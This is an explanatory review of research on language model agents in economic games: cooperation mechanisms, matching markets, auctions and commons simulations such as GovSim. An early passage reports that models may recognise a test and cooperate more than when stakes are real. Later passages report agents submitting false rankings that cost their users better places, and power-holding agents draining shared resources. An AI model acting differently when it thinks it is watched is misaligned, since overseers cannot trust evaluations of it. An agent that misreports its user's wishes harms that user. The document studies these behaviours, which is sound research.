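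GPT-4o often failed the second kind of test in the earlier experiment with a reversed payoff table. Ye and colleagues partly tested renaming on newer models. One of their prompts names the prisoner's dilemma, and two others give the same payoffs without the name. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 changed their cooperation by less than 10 points when the name was missing. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 points more than it did with the named prompt when the prompt described defection as exploiting the other person. When the prompt described the choice in terms of risk, it cooperated about 5 points more, which could be chance.

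The name alone therefore seems to matter little to these models. But the descriptions of the actions also changed, and the models could play similarly after renaming through either reasoning or recall, because the payoffs are still familiar. Changing the payoffs is a stronger test because reasoning and recall then lead to different choices.

Most of the models that Barrie and Törnberg questioned recognised a textbook game. A model that does so might also infer that it is being tested and that nothing real depends on its choice. If a model cooperates more when it thinks it is being tested, a simulation will overestimate how much it cooperates when real money is at stake. A rule-based agent plays the same way in both cases unless the modeller writes that distinction into its rule.

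## Do mechanisms designed for self-interested agents work on language model agents?

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules, such as an auction or a school admissions procedure, that turns people's choices into an outcome. Economists try to design mechanisms that produce good results even when participants care only about themselves. Several of these designs work well on recent language model agents, and some work better on them than on people. But mechanisms with similar theoretical guarantees have produced very different amounts of cooperation and honesty, so designers can't choose among them based on proofs alone.

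### Markets that work even with random traders

Some results may hold for almost any agent because they depend mostly on the mechanism's rules. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, studied double auctions, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices. They replaced the human traders with programs that chose prices at random. The only restriction was a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from paying more than the item was worth to them and sellers from selling below their cost. These "zero-intelligence" traders still captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

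Suppose an item is worth 10 to one buyer and 6 to another, and costs one seller 2 and another seller 8. The largest possible gain is 8, when the first buyer trades with the first seller. The budget constraint then stops the other two from trading at a loss. If the first buyer trades with the second seller and the second buyer with the first seller, the gains are 2 and 4, for a total of 6, or 75% of the maximum. Traders who continue until no permitted trade is left can't do worse than that. Random bids also make the better result more likely, because a bid drawn evenly from 0 to 10 beats one drawn evenly from 0 to 6 in 70% of cases.

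Language model agents should do about as well in a market like this if the harness rejects any bid that breaks the budget. In a small auction experiment from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two Llama models both reached the efficient outcome in all 30 runs. However, the winning bid matched the bidder's true value in every run for one model and in only one run for the other.

This reasoning applies to the total gain, not to how it is divided. In the example, the first buyer and first seller gain a total of 8 at any price from 2 to 10, but at a price of 9 the buyer gets only 1. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, likewise reports that simple simulated traders reproduce some market outcomes, but that other outcomes depend on how intelligent the traders are. A budget constraint also would not solve a social dilemma, because a player can defect while staying within budget.

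### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* uses four social dilemmas to test mechanisms meant to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. One is the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps a point or puts it in a pool, which grows by half and is split equally among all three. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

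The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and didn't name the games. Every combination of models played every game three times. Without a mechanism, the recent models almost always defected.

**Repetition** keeps the same players together, as in the repeated games described earlier. The chance of another round was 80%, above the 50% threshold for Grim players in the prisoner's dilemma.

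Under a **reputation** mechanism, agents get new partners every round and see their past behaviour. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium if agents treat each player as good until that player defects against a good player, and cooperate only with good players. An agent that defects gains a point now but loses the cooperation of its later partners. To apply this rule, an agent has to know whether a partner defected against a good player or a bad one. *CoopEval* therefore tested two versions, one that shows only the partner's recent rounds and one that also shows the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

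**Mediation** lets players hand their decision to a program whose plan they all know. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If your partner delegates, you get 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for yourself, because the mediator then defects on your partner's behalf. If your partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for you, which is your best reply. Delegating is therefore never worse than playing for yourself. A mediator that always cooperated would fail, because a player could earn 3 by staying out and defecting against a partner who had delegated.

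**Contracts** attach payments between the players to their actions. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma become:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| You defect | 3 - 2 = 1 | 1 - 2 + 2 = 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point would be enough, because a player gains 1 point by defecting. If both cooperate, nobody pays anything. The contract takes effect only if every player signs it, and signing is worthwhile because each player can expect 2 points with the contract and 1 without it.

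The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and voted for the proposals it approved of, and the harness picked at random among those with the most votes.

*CoopEval* proves that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms, provided that future rounds are likely enough under repetition and reputation. For the version of reputation with less information, it proves only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players may threaten punishments they would not want to carry out. Universal defection, with everyone refusing to sign or delegate, also remains an equilibrium, as it does in the ordinary repeated game.

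### How much cooperation each mechanism produced

The next table shows the share of possible gains that the agents achieved, calculated from *CoopEval*'s average payoffs. The share is 0% if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
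| Reputation, partner's history only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these figures are also the cooperation rates, because each additional cooperator adds the same amount to the total. The trust game figures only measure how often the first player invests, because the two players' total is the same whether or not the second player shares.

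Contracts and mediation did best on average, mostly because of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, where repetition did much worse. In both games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before they had anything to retaliate against. In the public goods game, an agent also can't punish one free rider without hurting the other player. Repetition came within seven points of contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and had the highest figure of any mechanism in the trust game.

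Contracts probably work well because an agent under a good contract only has to compare two payoffs, whereas under repetition it has to expect its partners to reciprocate. One good proposal is also enough for the whole group. Cooperating was at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, under 94% of the proposed contracts in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Mediation had a lower average partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice in its reasoning but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

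Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round, although the chance of future rounds was the same. The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, as the theory requires. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so an agent had little to gain from a good record. Cooperation was lower in all four games when agents saw more history, although this should have helped them tell justified defections from unjustified ones. By contrast, an earlier experiment that *CoopEval* cites suggests that people give more when partners change than when the same two people repay each other.

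As in the double auction, a high total doesn't mean that everyone does well. Under contracts, the version of Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have gained from everyone cooperating, while Claude earned 56%, though Claude's figure is very uncertain. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts. The harness also carried out mediators and contracts automatically, an advantage they may lack in practice. Two companies' agents would need a way to collect the payments, and agents that expected a contract to go unenforced would face the original dilemma again.

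### What selection for higher payoffs changed

*CoopEval* also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. The calculation starts with equal shares of the six models and runs for 1,000 steps. Each step multiplies a model's share by e raised to 0.1 times its payoff, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Even modest advantages compound, so a model that steadily earned half a point more than another would be about 150 times as common as the other after 100 steps.

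Without a mechanism, selection reduced the share of possible gains from 7% to 2%, because GPT-4o still cooperated fairly often and lost to models that defected. With a mechanism, selection raised the share from 59% to 99% under repetition, from 70% to 100% under mediation and from 80% to 100% under contracts. *CoopEval* didn't run the calculation for reputation, where constantly changing partners make it hard to assign a payoff to each pairing of models. Models that used a mechanism well earned a lot from one another, while models that misused it or relied on exploiting others declined. In one population playing a public goods game with contracts, Qwen went from the second-highest payoff to the second-lowest.

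Whether competition between models helps or harms cooperation therefore depends on the mechanism, as evolutionary game theory predicts. But this part of the study is itself a rule-based model. The language models didn't learn or change their behaviour, and the calculation only reweighted payoffs they had already earned. It also assumes that nobody introduces a seventh model that can exploit the other six.

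### Honest reports in matching markets

Many mechanisms depend on honesty rather than cooperation. Matching markets, for example, use the rankings participants submit, rather than prices, to assign students to schools or doctors to hospitals. An assignment is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched and no student and school would both prefer each other to their current match. Here, a mechanism is strategy-proof if no student can get a better place by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit.

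Deferred acceptance has both properties. Suppose three schools, X, Y and Z, have one place each. Ann and Ben both rank them X, Y, Z, and Cal ranks them Y, Z, X. School X ranks Ben above Ann, and school Y ranks Ann above Cal.

1. Ann and Ben apply to X, and Cal applies to Y. X holds a place for Ben and rejects Ann. Y holds a place for Cal.
2. Ann applies to Y, her second choice. Y prefers her to Cal, so it holds the place for her instead and rejects Cal.
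3. Cal applies to Z, which has a free place. Every student now has a school, so the places become final.

Ben gets X, Ann gets Y and Cal gets Z. This matching is stable, because Ann prefers X but X prefers Ben, and Cal prefers Y but Y prefers Ann. Ann can't improve her result by lying. If she ranks Y first, she still gets Y, and if she ranks Z first, she gets Z.

The Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools once used, makes every acceptance final immediately. If all three students are honest, Cal takes the place at Y in the first step and Ann ends up at Z. Ann could have had Y by falsely ranking it first, so the mechanism isn't strategy-proof.

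*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested both mechanisms and three others. In random serial dictatorship, students take turns, in random order, picking their favourite remaining school. In top trading cycles, each student points to a favourite school and each school points to its highest-priority student. Whenever the pointers form a loop, the students in it get the schools they point to. Both of these are strategy-proof. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance finds applications that displaced another student and then failed anyway, and reruns the procedure without them. This can give students better places, but the mechanism isn't strategy-proof.

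The agents ran on either GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five applicants and five places, and the researchers ran every combination of mechanism, preferences, story and model 100 times. All agents saw everyone's true preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. The prompts explained each mechanism without naming it or saying that honesty was the best strategy. The table shows how often applicants submitted their true rankings.

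| Mechanism | Strategy-proof? | Language model agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99-100% | 40-60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 70-90% (Gemini) | 56-96% |

The figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance come from markets with the same preferences and instructions as an earlier experiment with people. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions, so they allow only a rough comparison. Agents were least honest under the Boston mechanism, as theory predicts.

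Deferred acceptance also worked better than leaving the agents to negotiate. It produced a stable assignment in at least 86% of runs in every setting. When agents negotiated in random pairs for up to 30 rounds, they reached a stable assignment in at most 60% of runs in any setting. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better than those paired at random, and in a few settings they matched deferred acceptance.

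People were more honest under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance than under the ordinary version, even though only the ordinary version is strategy-proof. The language model agents were more honest under the ordinary version, as the theory predicts. But Gemini was less honest under top trading cycles, which is also strategy-proof, than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. GPT-5.2 was generally more honest under top trading cycles. Under several mechanisms, it was less honest when the prompt described a job market instead of a school or nursery, even though the rules were the same.

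### Why honesty has to be checked separately

An agent may not recognise that honesty is its best strategy, even when this has been proven. In random serial dictatorship, honesty is clearly best because a lie could only make the program pick something the student wants less. In top trading cycles, the student has to think through a series of exchanges to see this. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that some agents misunderstood the more complicated rules or looked too hard for a clever strategy, but their experiment couldn't separate these explanations. Agents also sometimes mentioned a mechanism's name or its best strategy in their reasoning without being prompted. Some of the honesty may therefore come from the training data, and agents might be less honest under a new mechanism that nobody has written about.

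Dishonest rankings can undermine a mechanism without anyone noticing. Suppose that Ann's agent plays it safe under deferred acceptance and ranks Z first. Ann gets Z, Ben gets X and Cal gets Y, which is stable according to the submitted rankings. But Ann and school Y actually prefer each other to their assigned matches. An administrator who sees only the submitted rankings can't detect the mistake, and Ann gets a worse place because of her agent's ranking.

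Errors also add up across a market. If five agents are each independently honest 95% of the time, all five are honest in 77% of markets. At 80% each, that falls to 33%. Not every false ranking changes the assignment, which is probably why deferred acceptance remained stable so often. Top trading cycles was more sensitive to false rankings. In some job-market settings, it produced an efficient assignment in under half of the runs. An assignment is efficient if no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Random serial dictatorship produced an efficient assignment at least 99% of the time in every setting.

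A mechanism that isn't strategy-proof carries a different risk, even if agents are mostly honest under it. Under the Boston mechanism, agents that lied often got better places, so they could find a profitable lie when it was simple enough. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, lying often left them worse off. The honesty rate there was 87%, which may be partly because profitable lies are hard to find. If so, a more capable model could be less honest. A strategy-proof mechanism doesn't have this problem, because better reasoning should lead an agent towards honesty.

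### Auctions where the honest bid is best

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 30 to you. If the highest rival bid is 25, bidding 30 wins the item for 25, a gain of 5, while bidding 20 loses it. If the highest rival bid is 15, you pay 15 whether you bid 20 or 30. A lower bid never reduces the price you pay, and a bid above 30 only adds cases where you pay more than the item is worth. So your best bid is what the item is worth to you, whatever the others bid.

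In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so a bidder who bids their true value earns nothing. When bidders' values are spread evenly from zero upwards and there are n bidders, in equilibrium each bids (n - 1)/n of their value. With three bidders, someone who values the item at 30 should bid 20, but only if the others follow the same formula.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' bids with the equilibrium in seven kinds of auction. GPT-5-mini, the only one built to reason at length, bid almost exactly at the equilibrium when bidders knew their own values. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B mostly bid too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku bid too much, as people usually do. Among these older models, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude bid closer to the equilibrium in second-price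 auctions, where the best bid doesn't depend on what the other bidders do, than in first-price auctions, where it does.

When an item has the same unknown value for everyone, as with drilling rights to an oil field, the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay. This "winner's curse" affected all five models, even GPT-5-mini, and was worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as it is for people.

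The format of a second-price auction also affects how well language model agents play it. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises step by step and each bidder decides only whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder pays the price at which the previous one dropped out, so the incentives are the same as with sealed bids, and a rule-based agent that maximised its payoff would do equally well in both formats. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models in both, with three bidders whose values ranged from $0 to $49. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's true value.

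| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | -$0.50 | -$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | -$1.60 | -$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | -$3.30 | -$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | -$5.30 | -$0.30 |

The clock auction makes the right choice easier to recognise. While the price is below your value, you get nothing if you leave, and you can't lose money by staying for the next step. Economists call a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where an agent could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. An agent can check this without considering every possible combination of rival bids.

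Better instructions can have a similar effect when changing the format is impractical. In a deferred-acceptance market with four students and four schools, all four of these models sometimes misreported their preferences. Briefly explaining that a rejected application moves on to the next choice cut the average ranking error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts that asked the agents to plan through the rounds or to think about the other participants' beliefs made their choices worse overall. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the other participants' plans don't affect the best choice, so thinking about them only adds chances for error.

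Zhu and colleagues chose these models because they still made enough mistakes to study. The more capable models they tested were already close to truthful, so the simpler formats and explanations could not improve them much.

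## Do findings about shared resources and sanctions carry over?

Groups of language model agents often use up a shared resource, as theory predicts for self-interested users, and they do worse when the resource is scarce or one agent has more power than the rest. Leaders can help, and so can rules the agents write themselves, though these rules helped little when the resource was scarce. Costly punishment has not sustained cooperation among language model agents, as it does among people. In the closest direct comparison of rule-based and language model agents, the rule-based farmers kept their community going, while most versions of the language model farmers left some households deep in debt.

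### The arithmetic of a shared fishery

A common-pool resource is a stock, such as fish or water, that anyone in a group can use and that overuse destroys. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users who each follow their own interest will ruin such a resource, an outcome he called the tragedy of the commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can avoid it by making their own rules, monitoring one another and using sanctions, which are penalties or rewards for members' conduct.

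GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts language model agents in this position. In its fishery version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each harvest, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely. If each takes 11, the lake starts the next three rounds with 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the fourth harvest empties it. The same happens if four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 15.

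An agent that takes one ton too many gains a ton now and leaves the group with two tons fewer next round. If the five agents share that loss equally, the agent loses only 0.4 tons. An agent that looks only one round ahead therefore overfishes, while one that looks further ahead may not, because the loss doubles every round.

In the 2024 experiments, the resource collapsed in 43 of 45 combinations of language model and scenario. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) attributes most of those failures to the models' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of harvesting. Those models are now far out of date.

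### Newer models at the same lake

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran the fishery with eight newer models, five times each, and added a rule that each agent had to get seven tons per round from its catch or savings, or drop out permanently. Five agents need 35 tons per round, well below the sustainable 50, but all five lasted the full 12 rounds in only 52.5% of runs.

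Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round, and its lakes lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but most of its agents starved while the lake was still healthy, leaving an average of 1.6 out of five at the end. GPT-5.4 Mini kept everyone alive in all five runs, and its total catch matches the bare minimum of seven tons per agent per round.

How a prompt tells a model to reason can matter as much as which model is used. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five copies of one Qwen3.5 model that could not communicate, and varied only how the prompt told them to think. The researchers ran 50 games for each of GovSim's three stories, which are about a fishery, a pasture and pollution. The table shows how many of the 12 rounds the resource lasted on average.

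| The prompt told agents to | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Predict the others' actions and respond | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Infer the others' intentions and complement them | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Work out how the task divides the work | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

Thinking about the other agents often made things worse because, as Yuan and colleagues explain, an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. The most successful prompt included an instruction to divide a resource into separate shares if one agent's use leaves less for the others. Some of the restraint therefore came from the prompt, but the agents still had to work out how much they could harvest sustainably. When the researchers removed the step for checking whether the agents' work overlaps, the agents divided up the whole pool instead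 of the half that could regrow.

The story alone, which a rule-based agent would ignore, could change how long the resource lasted by a factor of four.

### Scarcity and patience

According to standard theory, even selfish users may preserve a shared resource they depend on if they care enough about the future. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested language model agents against this prediction. Four copies of a model act as households that share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each copy's prompt contains an instruction to maintain its own electricity supply and a warning that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no request to cooperate. The copies can't communicate.

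If the reserve holds S units and has capacity K, it regrows each round by

r·S·(1 - S/K)

The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full, by rK/4 per round, where r is the growth rate and K is the capacity. With a capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours, that maximum is 13.75 kilowatt-hours when r is 0.917 and 9.17 when r is 0.611. The four households together need 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round, which regrowth can cover at the higher rate (abundance) but not at the lower one (scarcity). Under scarcity, they can still preserve the reserve by switching off flexible demand or contributing more of their own surplus.

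GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve under abundance. Under the more severe of two levels of scarcity, they nearly or completely emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The researchers also computed what purely self-interested households would do if each chose a fixed policy. Households that discounted the future by 5% per round preserved the reserve, while those that discounted it by 10% drained it about as badly as the language models did. Because the discount compounds, a benefit ten rounds away keeps 60% of its value at the 5% rate and 35% at the 10% rate.

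The agents therefore responded to scarcity in the expected direction, but a modeller who assumed patient households would have wrongly predicted conservation. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behaviour, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't conclude that the models actually discount the future by 10%. More reasoning effort greatly reduced depletion for Gemini but had no clear effect for GPT or Grok.

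### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added leaders to GovSim. In each of up to six rounds, candidates propose a harvesting plan and the other agents vote. The winner's plan guides the group but is not binding, and every agent still chooses its own catch in private. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and harvested 55.4% more in total.

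These groups also differed in their agents' personas. In the eight-agent elected groups, half of the agents were candidates with personas ranging from altruistic to competitive, while the groups without leaders had only neutral agents. Groups with one permanent leader offer a cleaner comparison. With GPT-4o agents prompted to be truthful, groups lasted 1.9 rounds without a leader, 5.8 under a permanent leader whose persona valued the group's reward, and 1.1 under a competitive permanent leader. Groups with elected leaders averaged 4.5 rounds.

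An election therefore mainly protected the group from a bad leader, since voters usually preferred candidates who cared about the group. The result also shows that a plan can have a large effect without enforcement. In a model of self-interested agents, such a plan matters only if following it is already in each agent's interest. The language model agents seem to have followed plans more readily than such a model would predict.

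### Bosses and kings

Borah's simulation gives one agent more power than the others. It adapts a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in which unequal power pushed groups of people towards the tragedy of the commons. For 12 rounds, four agents share a $120 pool that doubles after each harvest, up to its original size. Taking $3 from the pool earns an agent $1 but costs every agent, including the taker, $0.75 that round, so the taker gains $0.25 and the group loses $2. In GovSim, by contrast, agents earn nothing from fish left in the lake until someone catches them.

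A boss has the same harvest limit as the workers but moves last, after seeing their choices. A king also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king alone sees the size of the pool and can lie about it. Each table entry shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds in five runs.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
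| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Unequal power therefore damages a commons for most of these models, as it does for humans, and five others that Borah tested fit the same average trend. The effect ranges from none for GPT-4o under an honest king to complete collapse for GPT-5.

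When Borah tested the models on separate questions, GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable harvest every time, yet its groups lasted only a round or two under a king, so ignorance of the arithmetic doesn't explain the collapses. In the runs where GPT-4o and o3 kings kept the pool going, they took little until the last round and then took a large share, as a self-interested player should when preserving the pool no longer benefits it.

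### Laws the agents write themselves

Ostrom's work suggests that people manage a commons better when they help make its rules. In the second half of his study, Rehm let agents propose laws as short programs, test them on a copy of the simulation and vote on them. A law could cap catches, fine members, redistribute savings or expel someone, and the simulation then enforced it automatically.

In the abundant fishery, self-government raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, but the improvement is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Five of the eight models did better with laws, two did the same and one did worse.

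Self-government barely helped when fish became scarce. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56 tons, which allows a sustainable catch of 28 tons, exactly enough for four agents at seven tons each. A group that expelled one member early enough could feed the rest. The agents proposed 147 laws that could remove members but passed only five. Laws raised the share of runs that avoided starvation from zero to 2.5%. A shared treasury holding 100 units raised it to 27.5%, because agents could vote to redistribute savings. Extended reasoning raised it by the same amount, because agents became more willing to propose and pass expulsions.

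Rehm then took one expulsion law and changed how the ballot presented it. The law won 8% of votes when it removed a named agent immediately and 55% when the removal came later and the ballot named nobody. Truthfully naming the future victim cut support to 33%, although the law would have had the same effect. Adding a sentence about motives, much shorter than the personas described earlier, changed votes more. Under severe scarcity, 34% of votes favoured the voter's own removal. A reminder of duty to the community raised this to 91%, and advice to follow self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

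### Two kinds of farmer on the Amu Darya

The studies so far mostly compare language model agents with one another, with people or with a calculation. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, instead replaced the agents in an established rule-based model. The model simulates 100 years of farming households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Each household decides every year how many fields to irrigate. Upstream households get water first, and the rest flows into a lake where households can fish, in order of how close they are to the lake. Too much irrigation upstream therefore harms crops and fishing downstream.

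The rule-based farmer expects this year's water to equal last year's. If its last harvest was above subsistence level, it divides the expected water by the amount one field needs and irrigates that many fields. If the harvest was below subsistence, it adds one field if it can afford to. Otherwise it irrigates as many fields as its savings will pay for.

The language model farmer received a role, a persona and a list of facts: the predicted water, its past yield, the minimum income it needed, and the water and money each field required. It then had to choose the best number of fields. The list doesn't include the farmer's savings, which the written rule uses to limit spending. If the prompts also left out savings, the comparison was not fully matched, and some farmers may have overspent because their prompts didn't show how little money they had.

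Upstream households could keep farming under the written rule, while downstream households had only periods of fishing. The language model farmers showed roughly the same division. Neither community sustained farming and fishing together.

Wealth differed much more. Shi and colleagues report that the written rule supported the community, though unequally. With language model farmers, some upstream households grew rich while the poorest ended up in debt. The table shows the poorest and richest households' budgets after 100 years. In the last two rows, a program called Gambit calculated the farmers' choices instead.

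| Who chose the number of fields | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, altruistic persona | -1,204 | 1,638 |
| DeepSeek-R1, self-interested persona | -7,133 | 2,850 |
| gpt-oss-20b, altruistic persona | -2,250 | 1,782 |
| gpt-oss-20b, self-interested persona | -5,250 | 2,494 |
| QwQ-32B, altruistic persona | -970 | 2,193 |
| QwQ-32B, self-interested persona | -1,215 | 3,250 |
| Gambit, no tax | -246 | 3,310 |
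| Gambit, with tax | 4,042 | 4,620 |

With all three models, an altruistic persona reduced the poorest household's debt but did not eliminate it. The tax seems to solve the problem completely. With the tax, every household prospered and both farmed and fished throughout.

The tax makes farmers pay for the harm their irrigation does to others. An upstream farmer who plans s fields while the neighbour plans t pays 0.25·(s + t)·s. If both plan four fields, the upstream farmer's tax is 8. If the upstream farmer alone doubles to eight fields, that tax triples to 24.

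Shi and colleagues added this tax to a payoff formula and used Gambit to compute the Nash equilibrium between each pair of neighbours, so no language model faced the tax. The result shows that the tax works on agents that play the equilibrium, as economic theory predicts. It doesn't show that language model farmers would irrigate less if a prompt told them about the tax. Shi and colleagues conclude that changing payoffs works better than changing prompts, but they changed the payoffs for the solver and the prompts for the language models. A fair test would apply the same tax to the solver and the language models.

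### Paying to punish

Costly punishment lets players in a public goods game spend their own money to fine those who contribute little. In theory, it should fail among self-interested players, because each would rather let someone else pay to impose the fines.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a version in which seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joins either a group with sanctions or one without. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the members share it equally. Members of the group with sanctions get 20 more tokens, which they can keep or spend on one another. A token spent on reward gives the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment takes away three. If nobody in this group uses sanctions, each member earns 52 tokens when everyone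 contributes fully and 40 when nobody contributes anything.

Suppose all seven agents are in the group with sanctions and one contributes nothing. Before any punishment, it gains about 15.4 tokens compared with contributing fully. If the other six each spend one token to punish it, it loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. But if one of the six saves its token, the free rider loses only 15 and comes out slightly ahead. The agent that didn't punish also ends up one token ahead of those that did, so a population of imitators would tend to copy it until punishment disappeared. Evolutionary models that sustain punishment need an additional mechanism to prevent this, such as penalties for members who fail to punish.

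People do better than this theory suggests. In the 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach that the design follows, participants at first preferred the group without sanctions, but by the end about 93% had joined the group with sanctions. The next table compares the human results with the language models' results. "Punishments per reward" is total punishments divided by total rewards, and free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

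| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
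| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Only o1-mini came close to the theoretical prediction, and its contributions eventually fell to zero. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads models to free ride, but the evidence is limited. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning effort. The results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each come from a single run. The prompts also gave the agents no goal, leaving open whether they should maximise their own tokens.

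The most cooperative models matched people in joining the group with sanctions and avoiding free riding, but they hardly ever punished. They mostly used rewards, which are a weaker defence against a determined free rider. Rewards alone would make free riding unprofitable only if contributors received about 16 tokens more than the free rider in every round.

The high contributions also don't show that the sanctions worked. Agents chose their own group, so those that joined the one with sanctions may have been more cooperative already. A better test compares the same game with and without punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that, in such a test, punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language model agents by 0.25 to 2.32. The smallest drop is close to no effect, but no size of model came close to the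 human increase. Being punished in one round also had almost no relation to how much an agent punished others in the next. Contributions were no lower with the word "punishment" than with the neutral word "deduction", so the wording doesn't explain the drop. Bin Tareaf also found that costly punishment had the opposite of its intended effect.

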